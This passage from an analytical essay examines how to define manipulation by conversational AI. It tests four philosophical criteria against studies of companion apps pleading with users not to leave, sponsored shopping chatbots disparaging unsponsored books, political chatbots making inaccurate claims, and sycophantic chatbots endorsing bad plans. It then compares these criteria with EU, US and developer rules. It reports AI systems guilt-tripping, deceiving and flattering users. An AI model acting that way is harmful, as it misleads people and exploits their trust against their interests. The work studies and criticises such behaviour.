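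This result supports the hidden-influence criterion but doesn't prove it. It suggests that concealment is a large part of why this kind of influence works. But a criterion for manipulation has to define manipulation, and an influence can need to be hidden to succeed without needing to be hidden to count as manipulative. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, much as the car salesman used the same trick on the customer who saw through it. Klenk would call the attempts manipulative in both groups, and Susser and colleagues could too. On both views, people who know what a chatbot is doing should also be harder to steer.

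We also can't tell from the experiment which kind of concealment matters, because the warnings revealed the tactics and the aim together. If Bělohrad is right that manipulators have to hide their intentions, revealing the aim alone should produce most of the warnings' effect. If the psychological mechanism has to be hidden, revealing the tactics should have more effect. Telling one group only the aim and another only the tactics would help to decide between these explanations.

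It would also need a group that saw similar warnings on honest advice. People may discount any advice that carries a warning, in which case the warnings would also have made good arguments less persuasive. Smith and colleagues worry about encouraging indiscriminate distrust.

Users who recognise a manipulative strategy but fail to protect themselves from it challenge the hidden-influence criterion more directly. Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi (2025) call this the "recognition-behaviour gap" in *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI*. If it is common, the criterion misses many cases of manipulation, such as the buyer who knows the trick with the cookies and still offers too much for the house.

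DISARM's warnings about the manipulation protected most of people's beliefs, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they believed or planned to do. They reduced trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, belief change by 0.50, and plans to act on the advice by 0.52.

People who had seen the warnings also rarely confronted the chatbot. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. One person who challenged its motives wrote that the chatbot seemed to be "steering me to only that option". Those who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may already have been easier to persuade.

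None of this shows the kind of gap that would refute the criterion. A dishonest adviser can still give useful advice, and someone who recognises a sales pitch may want the product anyway. To find such a gap, researchers would have to identify people who noticed a tactic, did not want it to affect them, and then did what it was meant to make them do.

Sabour and colleagues provide only weak evidence on this point. In open comments after the purchases, 29% of participants who had talked to the agent with a list of tactics mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 13% of those who had talked to the agent without the list. Yet the two agents were about equally effective. The difference in comments could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not report whether the participants who noticed these signs were the ones who resisted.

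### From changed minds to endorsement

Under the against-values criterion, whether people move away from what they would endorse matters more than how far they move. Suppose a participant in PUPPET raises her agreement that AI can provide emotional support from 40 to 55. The study records a 15-point change regardless of what she would conclude after reading the research and thinking it over. If she would settle on 70, the chatbot has brought her closer to her informed view, but if she would settle on 30, it has misled her.

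Changes in belief are also more relevant to deception, as Tarsney defines it, than to manipulation, which he defines in terms of choices. Only Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. observed choices, and those were either imaginary or involved small bonuses.

Smith and colleagues came a little closer to measuring endorsement. After the conversation, they told all participants about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups. But participants had learned only that the chatbot had a motive, not whether its claims were true. The researchers also did not ask them to rate the original belief again, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3-point shift would have survived the disclosure.

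Another possible standard is what people conclude after structured discussion. Shen and colleagues mention a benchmark called DeliberationBench, in which language models tended to move political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, where people receive balanced information and discuss it. Such polls are a reasonable stand-in for semi-ideal conditions when the question is about a whole population, but they can't show whether a chatbot moved a particular person towards what that person would endorse.

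An experiment that measured this would need a choice that participants actually have to live with. Suppose researchers recruit 900 people who need a new phone contract and offer them three, which differ in price, length and data allowance. The experiment could run over two weeks:

1. On the first day, participants write down what matters to them in a contract and provisionally choose one, without any help from AI.
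2. A week later, they choose again, this time for real. A third of them have no assistant, a third have one instructed to help them decide, and a third have one with a hidden aim of selling the most expensive contract.
3. After another week, they receive all the relevant published information, in random order, from people who don't know which group they were in. They take as long as they like, rank the contracts by how suitable each was for them at the time, and can switch for free.

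Each person then has a provisional choice, a real choice and an informed ranking. The researchers can count the people who provisionally chose the contract they would endorse, then switched to one they rank lower. Suppose 30 in every 100 people who had the assistant with the hidden aim did this, compared with 8 in every 100 who had no assistant. The assistant then led about 22 more people in every 100 to make such a switch, though nobody could say which 22. The researchers would separately count people who moved towards the contract they would endorse, so that helping one customer could not cancel out misleading another.

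People may stick to a contract because they have already picked it. The researchers could test for this by letting half of each group skip the provisional choice and comparing the two halves' later choices. Free switching should also make it easier for people to admit they chose badly, and it limits the harm the experiment can do.

The assistant might also have changed what people endorse. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, about the same share of each group should rank the expensive contract first after reflection if the assistant had no lasting effect. If 20% do so in the group without an assistant and 35% in the group whose assistant was selling it, a week and many facts have not undone its influence. The individual rankings would then be an unreliable standard, and the researchers would have to rely more on what people wrote on the first day and on the rankings of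 those who had no assistant.

If each participant spent two and a half hours on it, the experiment would take 2,250 hours, which is in line with Tarsney's estimate for evaluating one model. With little extra time, the experimenters could also tell participants how their assistant worked and then ask whether they accept the way it influenced them, whatever they think of the contract. Some would probably be happy with their contract and still object to how the assistant sold it to them, much as the smoker might be glad she quit but angry about the fake test.

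## Four test cases from conversational AI

Researchers have measured how companion apps, shopping assistants, political chatbots and flattering chatbots influence people, so these systems are a good test of the four criteria. Two of the criteria have several versions. Tarsney's version of the against-values criterion is the most exact. The mistake criterion is easiest to apply by asking what the user, rather than the chatbot, would regard as a mistake under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, since a chatbot may not believe anything.

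### A companion that pleads with its user to stay

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which shows the company when it is about to lose their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. In long conversations the figure could exceed 50%.

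The researchers tested what six popular apps do at that moment. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, but none of Flourish's. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

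They then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye the researchers had written. People stayed an average of 16 more seconds after a neutral reply, 42 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and 98 after Jessie said it had one more thing to say.

Suppose the nurse with the early shift says goodnight to her companion, it replies that it needs her, and she stays for twenty more minutes. By the against-values criterion, the app has manipulated her, because she would endorse going to sleep. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the participants had nowhere in particular to go. But of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, so many of them were probably staying longer than they meant to. The verdict would be different for a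 recovering gambler who was logging off to go to the casino, because the same plea might keep him from something he would regret.

The plea also invites a mistake. It implies that leaving will hurt the companion, and guilt is inappropriate if nothing will be hurt. If the companion could suffer, as a lonely friend can, the guilt might be appropriate, and the plea would not count as manipulative by the mistake criterion. However, neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why the participants stayed. Some wrote back because they were annoyed, and 54% of those who answered this plea did so politely, as they might with a person. The plea can still be manipulative by the mistake criterion, but much of the behaviour that followed it may not have come from the mistake.

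Guilt may matter more after months with an AI companion than after 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. When one of them complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another had decided to delete her app, but said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Sixteen interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

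The nurse can read the plea and see that its point is to keep her there, so none of this is hidden influence. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another group, the needy plea made people much more inclined to stop using the app, but the promise of one more thing did not, even though it had kept people talking longest. To hide its influence, the app would have to learn when the nurse goes to bed and bring up an absorbing subject ten minutes earlier.

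Whether the plea meets the indifference criterion depends on why the app produced it. If training for engagement explains the plea, the app is manipulative by Klenk's definition. The differences between apps suggest that the business model may matter, since Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Chai carries adverts and still used these tactics much less than PolyBuzz.

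Another possible explanation is imitation. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a user-made companion based on a book character with a mental illness. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. If the threat came from the character's story, and nobody selected it for its effect on her, Klenk's criterion may not cover it. Yet the threat scared her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. The mistake criterion fits this case better, because the threat made her fear something that could not happen. One could also judge the case by who gains. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) quotes a definition of dark patterns that covers designs benefiting the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended.

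### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence the answers, and that each one is labelled and appears separately from the answer. The company chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user has responded to. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, gives the example of a Volkswagen advert below an answer about the best self-driving cars.

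The newer formats depend more on conversation. A language model now works out from several messages what a user wants and runs the auction for the advertising space, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an advert can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The potential audience is the 1.2 billion people ChatGPT reaches each week, a figure from OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

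An assistant could also sell products in its own answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored", and the study promoted these in five ways. The chat versions used five leading models, which produced similar results.

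| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting which books it promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

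The chatbots rarely told outright lies. They praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of a sale was how they treated the other books, which they described briefly and with caveats.

The chatbot leads the buyer towards a mistake by raising doubts about four books out of five only because nobody paid to promote them. It is also indifferent to her reasons, because it had to push the sponsored book whether or not it suited her. The label changes neither conclusion. Both would change if the chatbot described every book in the same way and recommended them according to what she had asked for, with an advert underneath, which is how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers. A Sponsored Agent is closer to the labelled chatbot in the experiment because it sells through the conversation, although someone who has just clicked on an advert has more reason to be on guard.

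Without the label, the influence is hidden. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any steering. With the label, the buyer knows which books have a sponsor but may not realise that the chatbot is criticising the others. The label and warning reduced sales of sponsored books by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. By contrast, Smith and colleagues' warnings, which explained both the tactics and the aim, prevented most of the shift in people's beliefs. The two experiments are too different for a close comparison, but their results suggest that disclosing an adviser's aim does little unless people can also see how the adviser pursues it. A notice saying "this assistant will criticise the books nobody has sponsored" might be enough to reverse the verdict.

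Shoppers may also be able to expose the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. If everyone knew this, one could argue that the influence was no longer hidden, because shoppers could easily become aware of it.

Chatbots told to hide their persuasion did so mainly by trying to persuade less, so the most hidden of the three persuasive chatbots changed the fewest choices. Using the hidden-influence criterion to rank these systems by how much they steer people would therefore give the wrong order.

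It is harder to say whether buyers ended up with something they would not endorse. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no better or worse than the others. But if a buyer is at all good at picking books for herself, a random replacement will tend to suit her less than her own choice. By that reasoning, the chatbot manipulates her, with or without the label, unless the sponsored book is the one she would choose after reading a chapter of each.

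The loss may be small. When offered a dollar instead of their book, between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it shows only that these people preferred their book to a dollar, not that they preferred it to the other four. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs. The loss is clearer in an earlier study described in *Just Ask for a Table*, in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

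### A political chatbot with a great many facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss politics with 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to moral values. Using personal information about the listener added less than one point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims also accounts for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders.

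In some versions, a second model picked each reply from at least a dozen drafts, choosing the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

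The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. It seems more likely that a chatbot pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence.

This is probably the clearest example of indifference among the four cases. The second model ranked replies only by their predicted effect on opinion. The verdict would change if the researchers had trained it to pick the reply that best helped people weigh both sides, even if it had often picked the same one. Gorin's politician raised the same problem, but the chatbot is a worse case because its arguments were often unsound. Nobody told most of these models to be inaccurate, but the selection did not exclude inaccurate replies.

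A voter who believes the false claims has made a mistake that she would want to correct. Even if all 22 claims were true, they might lead her to overrate one side's case. Under the mistake criterion, a chatbot that checked its claims and included the strongest evidence against its own position would not count as manipulative. Under Noggle's original version of the criterion, this chatbot might not count as manipulative either, because the researchers wanted to change opinions and didn't care whether the new opinions were mistaken.

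The influence is fairly open. Someone who talks to a chatbot that keeps arguing for higher taxes can tell that its purpose is to persuade her. She can't see the drafts it discarded, but the same is true of a human speaker. She may not notice that a third of the evidence is wrong, since few people will check 22 claims. By the hidden-influence criterion, this looks like ordinary, if unreliable, persuasion. That verdict would change if an app presented the same chatbot as a neutral guide to the election.

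Nobody knows whether these conversations led people away from their own values. The researchers chose the positions for political balance, not because they were correct, so probably not every shift was towards what people would think after hearing both sides. If a voter would have reached the same view anyway, the chatbot only persuaded them sooner, using inaccurate claims. A month later, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained, but that doesn't show that people would endorse the change.

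### A chatbot that agrees with a bad plan

A man has quarrelled with his brother over a loan and plans to boycott the brother's wedding. The quarrel was mostly the man's fault. He describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks what it thinks. The chatbot tells him that he is right to protect his peace of mind.

This sort of reply is common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the statement 47% of the time.

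In one of the same team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and half a point less willing to make amends. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

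If the man leaves the conversation thinking he has behaved well, he is mistaken about something that matters to him. The same words would be innocent if the brother had stolen the money. A tester could check whether the chatbot is indifferent to this by describing the quarrel again from the brother's side. If it tells the brother that he is right too, its answer doesn't depend on who is right, most likely because its training rewarded agreement. Klenk would judge the case differently if the chatbot had been trained to be candid and misjudged the quarrel because it had heard only one side.

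The man can see the praise, but he may not realise that the chatbot would have praised almost anyone. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. That would make the influence hidden, unless the chatbot said at the start that it tends to take the user's side.

People may discount flattery better than this suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. They found that sycophantic AI advice still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, though less so when the advice was made more sycophantic. They think users, on average, extract the useful information and discount the flattery, though many individuals could still discount it too little.

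The against-values criterion gives an odd result here. If the man was always going to boycott the wedding, the chatbot hasn't changed his choice, so it hasn't manipulated him on Tarsney's definition, however much he later regrets staying away. If he was wavering, and would endorse going once he had thought about it properly, it has manipulated him. Cheng and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which case is more common. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so the frank chatbot may have made people more contrite, rather than the flattering one making them less so.

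### Where the verdicts differ

The table gives the verdict on each case as described, before any of the changes that would reverse it.

| Case | Against values | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion says it needs the nurse to stay | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if training for engagement explains the plea |
| An assistant runs down unsponsored books, without disclosure | Probably, though the loss may be small | Yes | Yes | Yes |
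| The same assistant, with a warning and labels | Probably, though the loss may be small | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A political chatbot makes 22 claims, a third of them false | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot endorses the man's boycott | Only if he would otherwise have gone | Probably | Yes | Yes, if training for approval explains the reply |

The entries in the indifference column are almost all the same, partly because all of these systems were probably shaped by what gets results. That makes the criterion useful for deciding which systems to investigate. But it probably also applies to the Volkswagen advert, as it does to most selling, and few people would class a labelled advert placed below a fair answer with an assistant that disparages every rival product.

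The mistake column is uniform for a different reason: each of these cases includes something false or misleading. Without that, a case is less likely to meet the criterion, as with the customer who sensibly gave up on cancelling. If a companion truthfully warned the nurse that it would send her a notification every five minutes until she came back, that would clearly be manipulation only under the against-values and indifference criteria.

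The hidden-influence criterion is a poor match for what people resent. The needy plea made people want to abandon the app, though it isn't manipulation by this criterion. Shoppers steered by the undisclosed assistant, which does meet the criterion, were mostly content with their books. But people can't resent influence they haven't noticed, which is a reason to worry about hidden influence even if being hidden isn't what makes influence manipulative.

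### When users get what they asked for

The flattering chatbot did what the man seemed to want, but it still looks manipulative. One reason is that he wanted an honest answer as well as support, since people who ask whether they are right usually want to know. The chatbot presented its support as an opinion, so he couldn't tell that he hadn't received an honest answer.

We miss this if we apply the against-values criterion only to the boycott. The man also decided whether to trust the chatbot, and flattery has a clearer effect on that decision. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the frank one. If the man knew that his chatbot agrees with nearly everybody, he would probably not endorse relying on it for advice about his family. So it may have manipulated him into trusting it even if it didn't change his decision about the wedding.

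Some people may want flattery, but they can prefer it without endorsing it, just as the nurse prefers one more video. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that giving users a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic AI did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic kind, whose advice was more self-centred.

Users can also take part in their own deception, an idea that Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow from the media scholar Simone Natale in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*. They argue that chatbots deceive people through the same friendliness and ease of use that make them helpful, and that users contribute to the deception by treating the machine as a person. This seems right, but it matters whether users know they are doing it.

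Two of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed show the difference. One felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photograph of the place. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and later claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented but still felt less lonely. The other woman asked her companion whether it would look for her if it came into the real world. When it said it would find her right away, she concluded that it "probably really did love me". Both women got the comfort they wanted, but the first was enjoying a fiction, as the reader of a novel does, while the second seems to have been mistaken about what she was talking to.

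This suggests a rough test for influence that fits a user's wishes, which is to remind her of the relevant fact and see whether she still wants the influence. The traveller would pass, because she already knew the fact. The test doesn't work for pressure, since the nurse may know that her companion is software and still find it hard to leave. But it does work for flattery, because if the man learned that the chatbot had also sided with his brother, he might still enjoy the kind words, but he would be foolish to miss a wedding because of them.

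## Where laws and developers' rules draw the line

Lawmakers have to choose between the same criteria, but they need a test that a court can apply to a product with millions of users. Most combine a condition on how an influence works with a condition on the harm it does. The rules that AI developers write for their own models tend to omit the harm condition, which makes them stricter as written, although outsiders usually can't enforce them.

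### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
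2. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. They aim to make people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, or have that effect.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a companion app answers the nurse's goodnight by pleading with her to stay, and she stays for another twenty minutes. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how to apply each condition.

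The Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or if that is objectively its aim, even if nobody intended it. A system may pick up such techniques because its training data contain many examples, or because they earn good ratings from the people training it. The plea could count as purposefully manipulative under either explanation, whereas Klenk's account may cover it only under the second. The Commission also includes techniques that people notice but can't resist.

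Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions. Such manipulation is hard to distinguish from manipulation that a system picked up in training, because nearly everything a language model does comes from its training. A regulator would probably look mainly at the precautions. The Commission treats false statements similarly. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up may not be using a deceptive technique if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health or elections. This approach handles honest errors better than Tarsney's definition does.

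It is less certain that the nurse's case meets the second condition. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. The nurse knows she could go to bed and will be tired if she doesn't. The plea pressures her without hiding any of this. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that a decision should count as informed only if it is also free of manipulation. That definition would cover her case, but it would be circular because the law uses impaired decisions to identify manipulation.

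She meets the third condition, because she would otherwise have gone to bed. Like Tarsney, the legislators compare what people do with what they would have done without the influence, but they don't ask which choice people would endorse. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but the European Commission lets them consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for systems that manipulate only a few of their users.

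When the Act was still a draft, Franklin and colleagues also objected that it protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A feed could change someone's tastes now and her behaviour only much later. The Commission has since included effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but a regulator still has to link the technique to a change in behaviour, and that behaviour to harm. The news app that gradually gives its user a taste for extreme stories would be a difficult case.

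The nurse's case does not meet the fourth condition, because losing twenty minutes of sleep once is not significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and says that short-lived effects may count if they occur often. If the app kept her up every night until she became ill, the condition could be met. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The ban applies to the system, so an app that did this to some users could be illegal even though the nurse was not significantly harmed.

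This harm condition is the main difference between the ban and the philosophical criteria. The Commission is concerned with damage to people's health, property and finances, which may have little to do with what they value. The smoker whose app invented signs of lung damage has no case if quitting did her good. The man whose chatbot encouraged him to miss his brother's wedding probably has no case either, however much he regrets it.

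Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission thinks this provision can cover people in serious debt but not people who are merely lonely, because anyone can be lonely. Lonely users of companion apps therefore have to rely on the more demanding test in Article 5(1)(a).

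Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left both provisions unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, these bans became applicable on 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has no adequate safeguards. A similar test would make a ban on manipulation easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove that a user's decision was impaired. But regulators can usually identify a sexual image by looking at it, and they have no comparable way to identify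 a guilt trip.

It is hard to say how strictly authorities will enforce the existing ban. In early 2026, a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over prohibited AI practices.

### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The ban applies even if no significant harm results. The word "free" should make it easier to apply the ban to pressure as well as deception. But online platforms are services that spread their users' content to the public, so an app that offers only private conversations with an AI companion is probably not covered. The ban also excludes practices that EU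 consumer or data protection law already covers.

A subscription that is hard to cancel is usually a matter for consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the test is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission notes that, according to the EU's highest court, even accurate information can mislead if the way a company presents it distorts the consumer's decision. That could help a buyer whose shopping assistant gave only accurate information but described every unsponsored book unenthusiastically.

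The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. In October 2025, the digital rights network EDRi (2025) published a long background paper on the Act, and the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any proposal, so the Act is not yet law as of December 2026.

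### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. This test is close to the mistake criterion, but with an objective standard. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test depends mainly on the result and could cover open pressure.

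Both the FTC and the European Commission published lists of dark patterns in 2022. In *Manipulation by design*, Trzaskowski considers the important part of such lists to be how far a design impairs people's autonomy, so that they do things they "didn't mean to". But the FTC's two legal tests don't mention autonomy, so the agency has to argue that a design involves misleading claims or causes injury.

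The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US law, requires companies that sell automatically renewing online subscriptions to give customers a simple way to stop the charges. Requiring a forty-minute phone call to cancel would be hard to defend under that law, even if the sign-up page mentioned the call in large print. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult, but it did not admit wrongdoing.

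New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar notice whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Companies must also regularly remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts.

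The notices are meant to keep users from mistaking software for a person, but the nurse already knows that her companion is software and stays anyway. An early version of the California bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement, which would have come closer to the indifference criterion and might have covered the plea.

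### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that people should now have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a legal right is harder to create because it could easily be too vague or too broad. He would start by banning only the worst practices. He considers some manipulators thieves because they take people's money or time without their consent.

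Sunstein's Guardian article *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025) gives a more exact test. Manipulation is worst when people don't clearly understand that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and wouldn't consent to them with full knowledge. For example, companies should not bill people under terms they never actively agreed to, unless it is clear that they would have agreed if asked.

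This test combines the hidden-influence criterion with the against-values criterion, much as Goodin's did in 1980. Requiring both avoids many false positives. Because the ban makes an exception for people who would have agreed, a company can also escape it by guessing correctly about its customers. But the test works best where there are terms to agree to. The nurse's companion takes time from her, which could count as theft in Sunstein's sense, yet there is no contract to make clearer. The comparison with theft is also weaker for beliefs, because a voter whom a chatbot has misled may not have lost anything she could ask for back.

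Sunstein compares the right not to be manipulated to the right to privacy in 1890, when two American lawyers proposed it without being entirely clear about what it included. He thinks protecting consumers and investors is urgent but wants lawmakers to be cautious about regulating manipulation in politics. Rules covering the political chatbot that made inaccurate claims would presumably come later.

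### What developers require of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". Together, these rules amount to the bypassed-reason criterion plus an allowance, like Noggle's, for emotions that fit the situation. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which makes hiddenness evidence of manipulation rather than part of its definition. It judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to the against-values criterion.

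The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising them selectively. As in Klenk's account, the test is what the influence is for. But an assistant can flatter people without having an agenda, so OpenAI needed a separate rule against sycophancy. That rule was already in the Model Spec when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update two months later, which suggests that a published rule may have little effect if the training rewards something else.

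The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a capability threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. Models that reach the threshold require stronger precautions. The framework does not help in deciding whether a particular reply is manipulative. The definition in Akbulut and colleagues' study, also from Google DeepMind, is more useful for that.

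The table shows which criterion each rule most resembles and a case that it would probably miss.

| Rule | Closest criterion | A case it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bypassed reason, with significant harm | A fake lung test that gets a smoker to quit |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Bypassed reason, including some pressure | A plea in a private companion app |
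| FTC's deception test | Induced mistake | A companion that turns cold when its user smokes |
| FTC's unfairness test | None; it weighs injury against benefits | A nurse's flirting that gets a patient to take his medicine |
| New York and California notices | Induced mistake, about talking to a human | A plea from a companion its user knows to be software |
| Sunstein's legal test | Hidden influence and against values | A difficult cancellation process, announced in large print |
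| Anthropic's constitution | Bypassed reason | Sound arguments chosen only because they work |
| OpenAI's rule on agendas | Indifference, in part | A guilt trip copied from human writing |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | None; it measures capability for harm | One manipulative reply from a weak model |

None of the laws uses the indifference criterion, perhaps because a ban based on it would also cover so much ordinary selling. Developers could apply it more easily because they know what they trained their models to do.

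### Disclosure and annotation

Tarsney doubts that anyone could test every model for manipulation by studying its effects on people, because companies can cheaply adapt existing models for a marketing or political campaign. He proposes two safeguards that would give users more of the information they would have under semi-ideal conditions.

One is what he calls extreme transparency. AI-generated content would carry a mark, such as a QR code, that leads to the exact version of the model, the prompt someone gave it and its full, unedited output. Investigators could use the version to look for patterns across a model's statements, the prompt to see whether someone had told the model to mislead people, and the unedited output to detect selective quotation.

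The EU requires much less. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The book buyer would learn that she was talking to a machine, but not that the shop had instructed it to push certain books, which Tarsney's proposal would reveal.

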